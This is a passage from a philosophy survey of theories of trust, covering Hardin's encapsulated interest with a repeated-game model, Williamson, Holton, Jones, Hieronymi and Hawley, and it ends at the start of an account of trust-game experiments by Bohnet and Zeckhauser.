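People may encapsulate someone's interests because they want the relationship to last, or because they identify so closely with that person that his or her welfare matters greatly to them. The sociologist Karen Cook includes this second reason in her summary of Hardin's view in *Trust in Society* (2001), and says the account therefore covers mothers and children, and intimates generally. It excludes help that someone gives purely because it is right, although Cook suspects that many apparent cases of this also involve encapsulated interest.

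On this account, trust is a belief about another person's interests, so nobody can simply choose to trust. Hardin distinguishes trust from entrusting something to someone, which he regards as taking a risk. The farmer can choose to lend the baler, but she can only find out whether the borrower values her future favours, perhaps by lending him cheaper things first. Hardin thinks that such learning requires taking real risks repeatedly, because people who have never had anything to lose by each other may wrongly think they know how the other will behave. On this view, parents who lend the car to an unreliable teenager in the hope of improving him would be taking a risk on him without trusting him.

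If trust is a belief, there is also no general merit in having more of it. Hardin complained that most theories of trust are really theories of trustworthiness. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a 2009 collection that Hardin edited with Cook and the political scientist Margaret Levi, repeats his point that we may want the people we deal with to be trustworthy, but trusting them is good only if they are. It gives the example of trusting strangers met over the Internet, which can end badly.

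The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that this "cognitive" kind of trust ultimately cannot be distinguished from knowledge and power. Henry Farrell, who defends Hardin's account in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks this oversimplifies considerably. Hardin says it would be pointless to speak of trust when someone obeys us at gunpoint, because there is so little risk of default. The gunman has power over his victim and knows what she will do, but he has no reason to think that she counts his interests among her own. So trust as encapsulated interest is at least a special kind of knowledge, even if Becker is right that it is nothing more.

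### The repeated game

Hardin often appeals to the incentive that repeated exchange creates. A simple game shows how strong this incentive has to be. Each summer the borrower gains r by returning the baler as agreed. If he keeps it through the last dry fortnight and ruins it, he gains a larger amount t, but the owner never lends him anything again. He values later gains less than present ones, so he multiplies next year's gains by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, the following year's by d², and so on. The factor reflects his impatience and the chance that the lending will end because one of the farmers sells up.

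If he honours the owner's trust every summer, the arrangement is worth

r + rd + rd² + … = r/(1 − d).

If he exploits her trust now, he gets t and nothing afterwards. He does at least as well by honouring it if r/(1 − d) is at least t, or equivalently if d is at least 1 − r/t. With r = 2 and t = 5, d must be at least 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both courses are worth 5 to him. If d is 0.8, the relationship is worth 10, twice what he could gain by ruining the baler. If d is 0.5, the relationship is worth only 4, so he ruins the baler. He cannot do better by waiting a few years and exploiting her then, because he faces the same choice every summer.

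The game captures several features of Hardin's view. If t were less than 2, the borrower would return the baler even if he gave no thought to next summer (d = 0). His interests and the owner's would merely coincide. Only when t is greater than 2 does the relationship hold him back. The required discount factor also rises with the temptation. When t is 50, it is 0.96, so even a fairly patient borrower will cheat. Hardin makes the same point with the example of selling a house in return for twenty years of monthly payments that no court would enforce. He thinks that without enforcement even people in lasting relationships cannot trust one another with very large sums.

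The same arithmetic explains why this kind of trust fails near the end of a relationship. If both farmers know which summer will be the last, the borrower will compare 2 with 5 that year and ruin the baler. The owner can foresee this and will not lend it. That leaves the borrower no reason to take care of the baler the summer before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier summer. Faulkner raises this objection to Hardin, and adds that a one-off exchange has no continuing relationship for anyone to value. Yet people follow strangers' directions, which Faulkner counts as trust, and most people cooperate in experiments with one-off exchanges between strangers. Hardin can reply that such people are taking a risk, or that they believe the stranger is morally committed to behaving well. He accepts that some trust rests on belief in a moral commitment or a reliable character, but considers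 encapsulated interest far more common than either.

The game leaves out other parts of Hardin's view. The numbers describe the borrower's incentives, whereas trust is the owner's belief about those incentives, which may be wrong. The game also treats the relationship as a stream of payments. A borrower who is fond of the owner might feel so bad about ruining her baler that t falls below r, but the formula would represent his affection the same way as a simple lack of temptation. He also has only two moves, although looking after another person's interests usually involves many decisions.

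I think the most important assumption in this game is that the owner always finds out. Suppose the borrower can overwork the baler in ways that shorten its life, gaining 5 each summer, and that she notices only one time in four. With d at 0.8, he can expect 5/(1 − 0.8 × 0.75), or 12.5, from doing this every year until she catches him, compared with 10 from honest use. She would have to notice at least three times in eight for honest use to be worth as much to him as overworking the baler. Baier's negligent surgeon could hide harm in much the same way. A person's interest in keeping a relationship protects the other party only against harms that are likely enough to be discovered.

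### The charge that this is only reliability

Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, describes an employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them there so that he can daydream about having sex with them. His daydreaming conflicts with their interest in not being objectified, but because they don't know about it, he can ignore that interest and still keep them by taking enough of their other interests into account. McLeod argues that Hardin must call him trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew the main reason for their employment, and she thinks they would be right, because he reliably treats them well but for a reason that makes him unfit for their trust.

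Like the case of the overworked baler, this one depends on concealment, but the employer's daydreams need not cause any loss that the women would notice. Even if he paid them fairly for thirty years, they could still object to his reason for doing so. Their trust also fails Baier's test, which is whether it would survive if each party knew what the other was relying on, because he treats them well only as long as they don't find out why.

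Jones complains more generally that risk-assessment views do not distinguish trust from mere reliance, because they accept any motive. It is unclear whether Hardin holds such a view. McLeod cites him as a risk-assessment theorist, but also counts encapsulated interest among the theories on which the trusted person's motive matters. Both descriptions are partly right. Hardin requires a particular motive, which the alarm clock and the gunman's victim lack. But he seems to want that motive because it makes people likely to do what we need, and a risk assessor would want it for the same reason.

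Hardin's best reply to McLeod relies on the words "the relevant matter" in his own definition, since he thinks that A always trusts B to do some particular thing. The women may trust their employer to pay them on time and promote them fairly, because he does take their interests into account in those matters. They cannot trust him to regard them with respect, because there he ignores their interests altogether. So Hardin can agree that the employer is untrustworthy, provided it is clear what he cannot be trusted to do. This distinction is not ad hoc, since most people have trusted a colleague's work while thinking poorly of his character.

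Hardin can also answer the complaint that his account leaves no room for care, because one way to encapsulate another person's interests is to identify closely with her. A mother who looks after her child out of love is trustworthy on his account, as she is on Baier's.

These replies deal with much of the criticism, but not with betrayal. Suppose the borrower finds a richer neighbour with a newer baler, stops valuing his relationship with the owner, and ruins her machine. Hardin can say that her belief about the borrower's interests was true for years and has now become false. That gives her reason to be disappointed in her forecast or to regret not noticing the new neighbour, but it does not explain why she would think the borrower had wronged her. Faulkner makes the related criticism that Hardin bases trust on a judgment that is not evaluative, whereas to call someone trustworthy is partly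 to say that he acts as he should. Hardin could add that the borrower broke a promise or a local norm, but then his account would rely on the promise or norm rather than on interests.

### Williamson on calculation

The economist Oliver Williamson (1993) had already made a different objection to accounts of this kind. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, he argued that social scientists who define trust as a well-judged risk would do better to drop the word. In his best-known example, a shipowner needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs. He telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, and the manager of its Norwegian department lent him the money without a contract or other paperwork.

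The sociologist James Coleman had described the loan as a clear case of trust, but he explained it as a bet. *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen 2014) recounts Coleman's view that a rational lender should take such a bet when the odds of winning are greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If the bank stood to earn £20,000, the manager should lend only if he thought repayment more than ten times as likely as default, a probability of about 91 per cent. Williamson accepted this kind of explanation and pointed to what the bank knew about the shipowner and its prospects of future business with him. If that business were worth another £20,000, the threshold would fall to five times as likely, or about 83 per cent. Since the calculation already explains the loan, Williamson concluded, "invoking trust merely muddies the waters".

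Williamson also made the stronger claim that calculative trust is "a contradiction in terms". People are calculative, in his sense, when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take precautions that are worth their cost, go ahead only if they expect a net gain, and choose the partner who offers the largest one. Personal trust, for Williamson, involves not monitoring the other person, being inclined to judge them favourably or forgive them, and treating the relationship as a whole, on all-or-none terms. Someone who keeps checking whether another partner would offer a larger gain does none of this, so Williamson confined trust to personal relationships and denied it has a place in commerce.

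Under this definition, the farmer who works out whether her neighbour's d is above 0.6 does not trust him. But the contradiction depends on Williamson's description of personal trust, which Cohen says falls short of a full account. Hardin had no reason to accept that description, because he was trying to explain when people can sensibly count on one another, which they may do while still watching the alternatives. Hardin and Williamson agree about what motivates the banker and differ mostly over whether to call it trust.

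Cohen allows for trust in business by separating the reasons for trusting from trust itself. A firm might have good commercial reasons to rely on a supplier's commitment without a contract. If it then relies on the commitment itself, Cohen thinks, it trusts the supplier. If it does without the contract only because the supplier stands to make a large profit by performing, it is betting, though an outsider would see no difference. This distinction does not help Hardin much. In his account, calculation is part of trust itself as well as the reasons for it, because the trusting person's belief is that the other has an incentive.

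### Cooperation without trust

Hardin applied the word "trust" more narrowly than his critics sometimes suggest. He wrote in 2004 that trust is not an issue when he deals with shops. He needs them only to be competent, which includes understanding how much they depend on repeat customers. His example is John Wanamaker, a Philadelphia department store owner at a time when nearly every seller left buyers to look out for themselves. Wanamaker saw that he could attract far more customers by advertising a full refund on anything he sold, no questions asked. In Hardin's view, customers learn more from a reputation like Wanamaker's about the shop's future interests than about its past character.

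It is a little puzzling that Hardin does not call this trust, because a shop that wants its customers to return has a reason to look after their interests, which sounds like encapsulated interest. Perhaps he thinks the shop values its customers' business as a whole and would hardly notice the loss of one shopper. The repeated game does not distinguish between valuing a particular customer and valuing customers as a whole, because the shop gets the same 2 per round from one loyal customer as from a series of new ones who have heard good reports.

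Since people can maintain only so many relationships of the farmers' kind, Hardin needed another explanation for most of the cooperation in a large society. In *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), Cook, Hardin and Levi argue that this cooperation comes from institutions. An employer can give an employee great responsibility without trusting her, because he monitors her work. Professional societies regulate their own members, and in small communities people keep agreements because they fear for their reputations. *Cooperation Without Trust?* also argues that distrust can be useful, because it leads people to build institutions that reduce risk. The American founders, for example, designed checks and balances to hold officials to account because they distrusted government.

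State enforcement of contracts shows most clearly how this works. Without it, Hardin argues, people would have to limit their exchanges largely to those they deal with repeatedly, and keep even those exchanges small. Take again the house sold for twenty years of monthly payments. The buyer moves in at once, and from then on he gains by not paying. No ordinary acquaintance could be worth enough to him to outweigh that gain. But if the seller can take him to court, his incentives change. In the earlier game, a court that reliably takes 4 from anyone who exploits the other party reduces the gain from 5 to 1. That is less than the 2 a player would get by honouring the agreement, so he will honour it even with a stranger he never expects to see again. The seller needs to know that the court works, but almost nothing about the buyer. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi calls this kind of confidence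 assurance, as opposed to trust.

People can sometimes cooperate without either trust or a state. *Whom Can We Trust?* describes the Maghrebi traders, medieval merchants who did business over long distances and developed their own rules for dealing with one another because the trade was profitable. The rules worked because the traders shared a written language and a cheat was likely to lose status and friends as well as income. The example suggests that incentives can support cooperation without courts, but only within a group whose members can find out what the others have done.

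In his endorsement of the 2005 book, Williamson wrote that what economists call credible commitments, Cook and colleagues call encapsulated interest. The two concepts are less alike than this suggests. A buyer who pays because a court would make him has no interest in his relationship with the seller, and Cook and colleagues present such enforcement as an alternative to trust. But it is easy to see why Williamson liked the book, since, like his own work, it explains most commercial dealings without mentioning trust.

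A collection of examples can show that people often cooperate without trust, but it cannot measure how often. It is also unclear how far institutions can replace trust where nobody could specify in advance what the other party should do. A court can tell whether the buyer has paid, but it would find Baier's plumber much harder to judge. The three authors allow that trust may complement institutions. They point out that state enforcement lets people start a relationship with small risks and insures them if it goes wrong, so they can learn whether the other person is trustworthy.

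Some contributors to their later collection give trust a larger role. James Walker and Elinor Ostrom review experiments on shared resources and conclude that lasting cooperation has to rest on trust and reciprocity. They also report that incentives introduced by governments or markets sometimes make trust harder to build. If that is right, a court or a monitor may both substitute for missing trust and affect whether people come to trust one another.

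## Holton, Jones and Hawley, 1994 to 2019: what else could separate trust from reliance

Baier and Hardin both look for the difference between trust and reliance in the motives of the trusted person. Holton instead asks what is distinctive about the attitude of the person who trusts.

### Holton: the participant stance

Holton proposed in 1994 that to trust someone is to rely on them from the "participant stance", the standpoint from which responses such as resentment and gratitude make sense. The idea goes back to P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 called these responses reactive attitudes and connected them with holding someone responsible. People direct them at other people but not at objects. A driver may swear at a car that won't start, but once she has calmed down she does not think the car owes her an apology.

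On this account, A trusts B to do something when A relies on B to do it, treats B as a person responsible for her actions, and is ready to feel betrayed if she does not do it. These conditions all describe A, and they leave open B's motives and whether B knows that A is relying on her. The confidence trickster fails the last condition, because he is not ready to feel betrayed when a victim keeps her money. Cogley doubts that the stance alone can exclude him, and a trickster can regard his victim as a responsible person while he robs her. The readiness to feel betrayed seems to be the main condition that excludes him.

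The conditions do not include a belief that B will come through, so Holton could say that people sometimes decide to trust. His example, which Hieronymi (2008) examines closely in *The Reasons of Trust*, is a drama class exercise. One person stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed while the others spin her round until she is disoriented. She then lets herself fall, arms down and knees straight, for the others to catch. Just before falling she considers whether to do it. It feels to her like deciding to trust, and Holton thinks it is. She may decide to trust the others even if she is very unsure that they will catch her, perhaps because the class will go better if its members trust one another.

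Jones and Philip Nickel both objected that Holton does not explain what would justify a feeling of betrayal. Suppose a friend has agreed to collect a patient from hospital and her car breaks down on the way. The patient relied on her from the participant stance, but it would be unfair of him to feel betrayed. Holton could answer that the patient can be ready to feel betrayed and still drop the feeling once he hears about the car. That answer is reasonable, but Holton would still need to explain when the feeling is deserved.

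Margaret Urban Walker offered a partial answer in 2006. In her view, holding people responsible means expecting them to act as they should, as well as predicting that they will act in a certain way. Philosophers call the first kind of expectation normative. Kant's neighbours only predicted when he would walk, so he could not wrong them by being late. The patient has a normative expectation of his friend, which she would violate by forgetting him but not by breaking down. Walker places almost no limit on motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a person can be trustworthy out of goodwill, pride in a role, an impersonal sense of obligation or even fear of penalties, as long as the person acts as she should. Her account therefore explains betrayal without appealing to goodwill, but it also treats as trustworthy some people whom Baier would say we merely rely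 on.

### Jones in 1996: optimism about someone's goodwill

Jones kept Baier's goodwill in her 1996 paper and added to it. Cogley, who criticises her account, still thought it the best available when he wrote in 2012. On that account, A trusts B in some area of their dealings when

1. A is optimistic that B's goodwill and competence extend to that area, and
2. A expects B to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought" that A is counting on her.

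The area matters because optimism about someone rarely covers everything. A patient may be optimistic about her doctor's goodwill and skill in medicine but have no view on how he would look after her dog. Jones remarks that incompetent people deserve our trust almost as little as malicious people do.

The second condition deals with two cases that goodwill alone handles badly. The first is the person who is kind to everybody. A man might clear snow from the whole street each winter out of general benevolence, and his neighbours might plan on it without trusting him to do it. His kindness does not depend on whether anyone in particular is relying on him. The second case is unwelcome trust. When a mere acquaintance begins to lean on someone as he would on a close friend, she may well resent it. She objects to his counting on her, and is unlikely to mind his thinking that she has goodwill. Trusting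 her must therefore involve counting on her.

The thought that A is counting on her doesn't have to outweigh everything else B cares about. A friend who misses dinner because her child is ill may still have been moved by the thought that she was expected. But Jones adds that A would not trust B if A thought that other considerations would reliably outweigh it. A brother might always listen to his sister's requests with real concern and always have something more pressing to do. She may believe in his goodwill and competence, but she does not trust him to help her.

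The most disputed word in Jones's definition is "optimism", by which she means an affective attitude, closer to an emotion than to a belief. Emotions are partly tendencies to notice certain things and interpret them in a certain way. A woman who resents her neighbour sees him as a manipulative exploiter. If he offers to lend her a ladder, she wonders what he wants, and it is hard to get her to consider evidence that he is merely being friendly. Jones thinks trust shapes interpretation in the same way, but favourably. One supposes that a trusted friend who is an hour late was delayed by bad trains, but if someone one distrusts is equally late, one takes it as a sign of contempt. Jones writes that optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

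Jones's example is Othello, who trusts his ensign Iago. The audience can see that Iago is plotting against him, and the signs are plain enough to anyone not already on Iago's side. Othello hardly perceives them as signs, so he does not weigh them as evidence. Jones concludes that trusting people are easy to fool, because the truth may lie where they are not looking. Baier described a different danger, in which the trusted person hides the harm, whereas Othello could have noticed much of the evidence had he not trusted Iago.

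Because Jones treats trust as affective, she can also say that trust can be justified when the matching belief is not. People often trust new colleagues or doctors on less evidence than they would want for a firm prediction, and we do not usually call them unreasonable. She concludes that trusting is more like hoping than like predicting.

### Hieronymi and the case for belief

Cogley accepts that trust biases people in favour of those they trust, but denies that this shows trust to be affective. Psychologists describe a halo effect, in which a favourable overall judgment of someone spreads to particular traits, so that a person who seems courageous also seems to have good judgment. If beliefs can produce this effect, Othello's blindness might come from a belief about Iago rather than a feeling. Other instances of the halo effect, though, begin with finding someone likeable or attractive,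 which is at least partly a feeling. The bias is therefore compatible with trust being either a belief or an affective attitude, and deciding between the two views requires a different argument.

Hieronymi's argument rests on the reasons for which people trust. Trusting someone might strengthen a friendship, spare someone's feelings or be part of a parent's role. Such considerations show that trust would be good in a particular case, but she argues that none of them is a reason for which one person trusts another to do a particular thing. To the extent that they seem to be what gets someone to trust, that person does not trust. The reasons that count bear on whether the other person is trustworthy in the matter, so they are reasons for believing something.

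Hieronymi returns to the drama class and compares two students who both let themselves fall. The first asks herself whether she trusts the others and concludes that they will catch her. If she still feels afraid, she will regard the fear as irrational, like a fear of the dark, and reassure herself that people in this game always catch each other. The second is unsure whether they will catch her. Her fear reflects that doubt, so she cannot dismiss it and has to tell herself that falling is worth the risk. Hieronymi calls the first case full-fledged trust and the second entrusting, since the second student puts her body in the others' hands while doubting them.

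Entrusting despite doubt can hurt the person on the receiving end, although the doubtful student may seem to deserve more credit because she had more to overcome. Suppose two friends arrange to meet at a restaurant, and one hears that the other has had a better invitation for the same evening. She doubts that he will come, decides to go anyway, and tells him so when he arrives. He is likely to be more hurt by her doubt than impressed by her decision. If he had stood her up several times before, he could hardly complain, but both could still imagine a fuller trust that his behaviour had made inappropriate.

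The contrast is sharper when someone asks only to be believed. A woman accused of a serious mistake tells her friend that she did not make it and asks him to trust her. He could act as if she were innocent, but that would only give her the benefit of the doubt, and she wants him to believe her. Holton holds that he can decide to trust her to speak truthfully and so come to believe what she says. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable. If the friend is rational, he will give it up as soon as he notices that he acquired it for the sake of the friendship, which has no bearing on whether she made the mistake.

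Hieronymi objects to Jones's view in particular by asking what kind of control people have over trust. People control beliefs and intentions by settling a question, such as whether it will rain or whether to go out. They can suppose something for the sake of argument, or picture world peace, for any reason that makes it worth doing. Hunger and pain come over them, and they can only manage these states, for example by eating. If trust were like hunger, she argues, it would be odd to call anyone's trust unjustified, though we might say the person had managed it unwisely. If trust were like picturing world peace, a person could trust someone in return for a bribe, and the trust would reveal nothing about what she thought of them. Trusting someone therefore seems to involve settling a question, as belief and intention do, most plausibly whether the person will do what one is counting on them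 to do.

A defender of Jones could reply that the list leaves out emotions such as fear. Nobody chooses to be afraid in return for a bribe, and the first student's fear shows that being afraid is not a matter of settling a question. Yet we call a fear of harmless spiders unjustified. If trust resembled fear in these ways, it could be open to criticism without being a belief. Hieronymi allows that many attitudes do not fit neatly into her categories, so her argument here seems weaker than her examples.

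She also acknowledges a difficulty specific to belief. If the accused woman's friend believed her only because her past statements had proved accurate, he would be treating her like a good thermometer. He might be disappointed if she turned out to be wrong, but he could not claim that she had betrayed him. Even believing that she is trustworthy would not be enough for trust, because a trickster might use her trustworthiness as evidence in the same way.

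Hieronymi offers what she calls a sketchy solution. Someone who intends to go to a lecture at noon bases her expectation of being there on her reasons for going, such as the speaker's being a friend, rather than on a study of her own psychology. Similarly, when she trusts a colleague to bring the slides, she treats his reason for bringing them, above all that she is counting on him, as grounds for expecting them. In the background she assumes that he is competent and well-meaning. Hieronymi takes the point about counting on someone from Jones, and she admits that "in the background" still needs explaining.

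Each side can explain some uses of the word. On the strict use, which Hieronymi calls the purist's, people trust only as far as they have this kind of trusting belief. On a more liberal use, they trust as far as they expose themselves to betrayal. Someone who tells a vital secret to a person she half expects to repeat it trusts a great deal in the liberal sense but very little in the purist's. To support the purist, Hieronymi compares two women who each tell a friend the same secret, one in full confidence and the other with doubts that she overrides to build the friendship. Both friends repeat the secret in the same circumstances. The first woman loses her faith in her friend as well as her secret, while the second can tell herself that she never fully believed her friend would keep it. The example makes it plausible that belief deepens a betrayal, but not that trust is impossible without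 belief.

Frost-Arnold (2014) takes a middle position. She holds that trusting someone to do something means using the proposition that they will do it as a premise in practical reasoning. A person can use a premise because she believes it or because she has accepted it for the purpose at hand. Her account therefore covers the parents who lend the car to a teenager they have doubts about, since they can plan on his driving carefully without believing that he will. But it resembles Holton's definition of reliance so closely that something further must distinguish trust from relying on the weather forecast.

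Neither belief nor optimism by itself separates trust from reliance, since people can believe that an alarm clock will ring, or be optimistic about the weather, without trusting either. In Jones's and Hieronymi's accounts, trust differs from reliance in what is believed or hoped for, which is that another person will take one's dependence on her as a reason. Jones kept this idea in her later work but dropped the requirement of goodwill.

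### Trust-responsiveness

By 2012 Jones thought that neither the narrow nor the broad reading of "goodwill" worked. Read narrowly, it means friendly feeling, but a patient can trust a nurse who has no such feeling towards her. Jones's own broad reading of 1996 had made the word "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, even one that has nothing to do with the person who trusts. A conscientious nurse, for example, may be thinking only of her own standards. If we say that both she and a loving mother act from goodwill, we give two different motives the same name without explaining what makes either woman trustworthy.

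Jones now defined trustworthiness without appealing to goodwill. B is trustworthy for A in some area if and only if B is competent in that area and would, if A counted on her there, take that as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on her to do. Suppose a nurse finishing her shift learns that a frightened patient has been counting on her to be there for a procedure. If she is trustworthy, she will take this as a compelling reason to stay. Jones allows that the nurse might do so because she is fond of him, because she is conscientious or because she thinks it her duty. Jones excludes indifference and ill will, since someone who is indifferent to the patient has no reason to care whether he is counting on her.

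Jones may not have moved far from Baier, since the distinction between a reason and a motive is a fine one here. Baier's minimal goodwill might be little more than giving some weight to another person's dependence. But Jones can include the dutiful nurse without deciding whether duty is a form of care. She can also explain why fear is different. A surgeon who is careful only because he fears a lawsuit does not treat his patient's dependence as a reason. If the law changed, the patient would depend on him just as much, but he would no longer have a reason to be careful. Walker would still call him trustworthy as long as the law lasts and he does what he should.

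Jones also defends the concept by considering why people need it. People depend on one another and can recognize this, so one person can do something because another needs it done. Reliable machines and regular habits can be useful to those who depend on them, but they don't respond to that dependence. In her view, we talk of trust and trustworthiness to pick out this kind of response and encourage it. She adds that we also want trustworthy people to let us know which of them we can count on, and for what, so that we can place our trust well.

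Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2017) put more weight on communication. On their account, A trusts B to do something when A relies on B openly and expects B to count this evident reliance as a reason for choosing to do it. A has to make clear to B that A assumes B will prove reliable. This explains a feature of the parents and the car that is awkward for the belief theory. By handing over the keys openly, the parents give the teenager a reason to be careful that he did not have when the keys were in a drawer. They may not know whether this reason will move him, but a private bet on his behaviour could not have given it to him.

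The requirement that B know of the reliance conflicts with Baier's view that people constantly trust others who are unaware of it, like the reader in the library who trusts the strangers near her not to harm her. Strangers who have not noticed her cannot respond to her reliance. Jones's definition reduces the difficulty because it concerns what they would do if she counted on them, so they may be trustworthy without knowing that she trusts them. McGeer and Pettit seem to have to say that the reader merely relies on the strangers, or trusts them in some other sense.

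Jones's own *Trust and Terror* (2004) describes a "basal trust" that terror often undermines and that three-place analyses, of the form "A trusts B to do X", fail to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*. A passenger who boards a train without thinking about the other passengers is not counting on any of them for anything in particular. She may discover only after an attack, when she can no longer board so easily, that she had trusted them. Trust-responsiveness describes dealings between people who are aware of each other, so it explains less about the confidence that lets strangers share a carriage.

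### Hawley: relying on a commitment

Hawley raised a different problem for theories that appeal to normative expectations. They describe how trusting people regard one another, but not what facts make it appropriate to have such expectations of someone. Suppose her partner relies on her to cook for him every evening. He regards her as a responsible person rather than an appliance, so he relies on her from the participant stance. Still, he need not be trusting her to make dinner, and he should not feel betrayed if one evening she doesn't. She would dislike it if he turned her cooking into a matter of trust. Hawley's explanation is that she has made no commitment to cook every evening.

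In the account Hawley published in 2014 and developed in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), A trusts B to do something when A believes that B has a commitment to do it and relies on B to meet that commitment. B is trustworthy in some respect if she does what she is committed to doing, whatever her motive. A need not think that B will act because of the commitment, only that B has one and will do what it requires.

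This gives a simple explanation of the colleague who always arrives early with the keys. She has never committed to being early, so if she is not, the man waiting outside can only be disappointed. If she had told him the day before that she would let him in, he would have been trusting her and might feel let down, even if everything else, including her feelings about him, were the same.

Hawley understands commitments broadly. People can acquire them by promising or by taking on a role, and commitments can be trivial, unspoken or unwelcome. They need not be commitments to the person who trusts. If a girl's friend promises to take her home from a party, the girl's mother can trust the friend to do it, although the friend promised the mother nothing and may not know that she has heard about it. On this view, trust is about as common as Baier thought, but it does not require goodwill towards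 everyone who trusts.

Hawley's argument from distrust supports the same conclusion. People can be hurt or angry to learn that a colleague distrusts them for no good reason, but they may not mind if the colleague merely doesn't rely on them. A theory of trust should also explain what distrust adds to not relying on someone. If trust is reliance on someone's goodwill, distrust would seem to be not relying on them and expecting ill will, but we distrust careless people without thinking that they bear us any ill will. On Hawley's account, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and not to rely on them to meet it. This covers distrust of a careless babysitter as well as a malicious one.

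Hardin's account faces a similar difficulty. If trusting someone means believing that she has made our interests part of her own, distrusting her might mean believing that she has not. Yet most people in the world have never heard of us and have no interest in a relationship with us, and we do not distrust all of them.

Jason D'Cruz has a counterexample to Hawley's account of distrust. A financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default on their loans. He believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay, but he does not rely on them to do so, since he will profit if they fail. On Hawley's account, he distrusts them. But he may think no worse of these borrowers than of any others and simply consider the insurance a good bet. Distrust seems to require an unfavourable view of the person, which Hawley's two conditions do not guarantee.

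Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, objects to the idea that distrust is a form of non-reliance. Baier's customers distrust the shop but still rely on it. Kirton says that the word "trust" covers both an activity, relying on someone, and a state of mind, feeling assured about them. Distrust is the opposite only of the state of mind. A person can therefore trust someone in the first sense while being wary of them, and can also be uncertain, neither assured nor wary. Hieronymi draws a similar distinction between entrusting and full-fledged trust, although she starts from reasons for belief rather than from distrust.

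### The shipwrecked sailors

Kirton's best-known objection to Hawley, from 2020, concerns a navy veteran who survived the sinking of his ship. He and other enlisted men were struggling in the water while the officers sat fairly safely in lifeboats. The navy rescuers who arrived had a commitment to save officers first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the veteran trusted them to ignore it and rescue the drowning men. They did their military duty, he nearly drowned, and he felt betrayed. If he was right to call his attitude trust, then people can trust others to act against their commitments, and trust cannot consist in relying on someone to meet a commitment.

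One could reply that, on Hawley's broad notion of commitment, sailors who find men drowning arguably have a commitment to help those in the greatest danger because of their role or the circumstances, even if they promised nothing. The rescuers would then have had two conflicting commitments, and the veteran would have trusted them to keep the more important one. This reply saves the account in this case but could weaken it in others. If we find a commitment wherever someone justifiably feels betrayed, commitments no longer explain when that feeling is justified. Jones gave up broad goodwill for much the same reason.

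Another possible reply is that the veteran's feeling may not show that he trusted the rescuers. Hieronymi points out that someone can be betrayed without having trusted, for instance by a politician in whom she had no confidence. Kirton argues in his thesis that betrayal matters to us because we need secure attachments to particular people and a sense of belonging to a group, which could explain the veteran's feeling. The rescuers were men of his own navy who left him in the water because of his rank, and that would be hard to forgive whether or not he had trusted them beforehand.

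Baier's poisoned shop raises a further difficulty for Hawley. The customers believe that the strangers around the shelves have a commitment not to poison the food, since everyone has, and with guards in place the customers rely on the strangers to keep it. Motive does not matter on Hawley's account, so it seems to imply that the customers trust these strangers, but Baier says that they no longer do. Hawley might answer that the customers rely on the guards to prevent poisoning, not on the strangers to meet a commitment. But a deterred poisoner does keep his commitment, for a bad reason, and she has said that the reason is irrelevant. Her account separates trust from reliance on clocks and habits very well, but it is much less successful with reliance on frightened people, which is the contrast Baier began with.

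### What each account requires

None of these accounts is generally accepted, and some philosophers now think the word "trust" covers several kinds of reliance that have nothing else in common. The accounts differ in what they require of the trusted party. *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* (Shemmer 2024) lists among the unsettled questions whether a trustworthy person must be moved by direct concern for the one who trusts her, and whether her motivation must come from realising that someone trusts her. The accounts also differ on whether a party without feelings could qualify.

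That last question concerns the feelings of the trusted party, which are easy to confuse with those of the person who trusts. The readiness to feel betrayed that Holton requires and the optimism that Jones's 1996 account requires both belong to the person who trusts. Of the conditions on the trusted party, goodwill is the hardest to meet without feelings, at least if it means care for someone. A person who feels nothing for anybody might still keep up a relationship for what it brings her, treat another's dependence on her as a reason to act because she thinks it her duty, or do what she has committed herself to do.

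Organisations are a test case because a firm has obligations but no feelings. Hawley recommended abandoning the idea of trust in groups and speaking of their reliability instead, although her own account might seem to allow people to trust firms to meet their commitments. At least one later writer has argued that an account based on commitments can cover groups. The answers in the last column of the table are therefore inferences from each account's conditions, and the philosophers named might not accept them.

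| Account | Must the trusted party have a particular motive? | Must it know that someone trusts it? | Could a party with no feelings qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier) | Yes, goodwill towards the one who trusts or towards what that person has entrusted | No | Probably not, unless care is possible without feeling |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | Yes, usually an interest in continuing the relationship | No, but it must value the relationship | Yes, if it has interests that the relationship serves |
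| Participant stance (Holton) | No | No | Only if it is a fit object of resentment and gratitude |
| Trust-responsiveness (Jones from 2012, McGeer and Pettit) | No single motive, but Jones rules out indifference and ill will | Yes for McGeer and Pettit; for Jones, it must be ready to respond if it learns that someone is counting on it | Yes, if it can treat another's dependence as a reason |
| Commitment (Hawley) | No | No | Yes, if it can have commitments |

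## Experiments on control, contracts and betrayal since 1994

Philosophers have mostly argued about trust from imagined cases, but economists, psychologists and sociologists have also run experiments, most often with a trust game. One player, the sender, can keep a sum of money or pass it to a partner. Passing it on increases the total, and the partner then either shares the proceeds or keeps most of them. The game records only whether the sender passes the money on, which a sender can do while doubting that the partner will share. Hieronymi would call this entrusting rather than full-fledged trust. To learn more about senders' reasons, experimenters have asked them what they expect, replaced the partner's choice with a lottery, or bound the partner with a contract.

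### Taking a chance on a person

Baier contrasts betrayal with mere disappointment. If betrayal hurts more, a sender should want better odds before trusting a person than before entering a lottery with the same payoffs. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested this in *Trust, risk and betrayal* with 145 people from the Boston area.

Thirty-one pairs played their trust game. A sender who played safe left both players with $10. If he trusted his partner, she chose whether they got $15 each or she got $22 and he got $8. Another 29 pairs faced the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn replaced the partner's choice. A further 25 people faced the draw with no partner.

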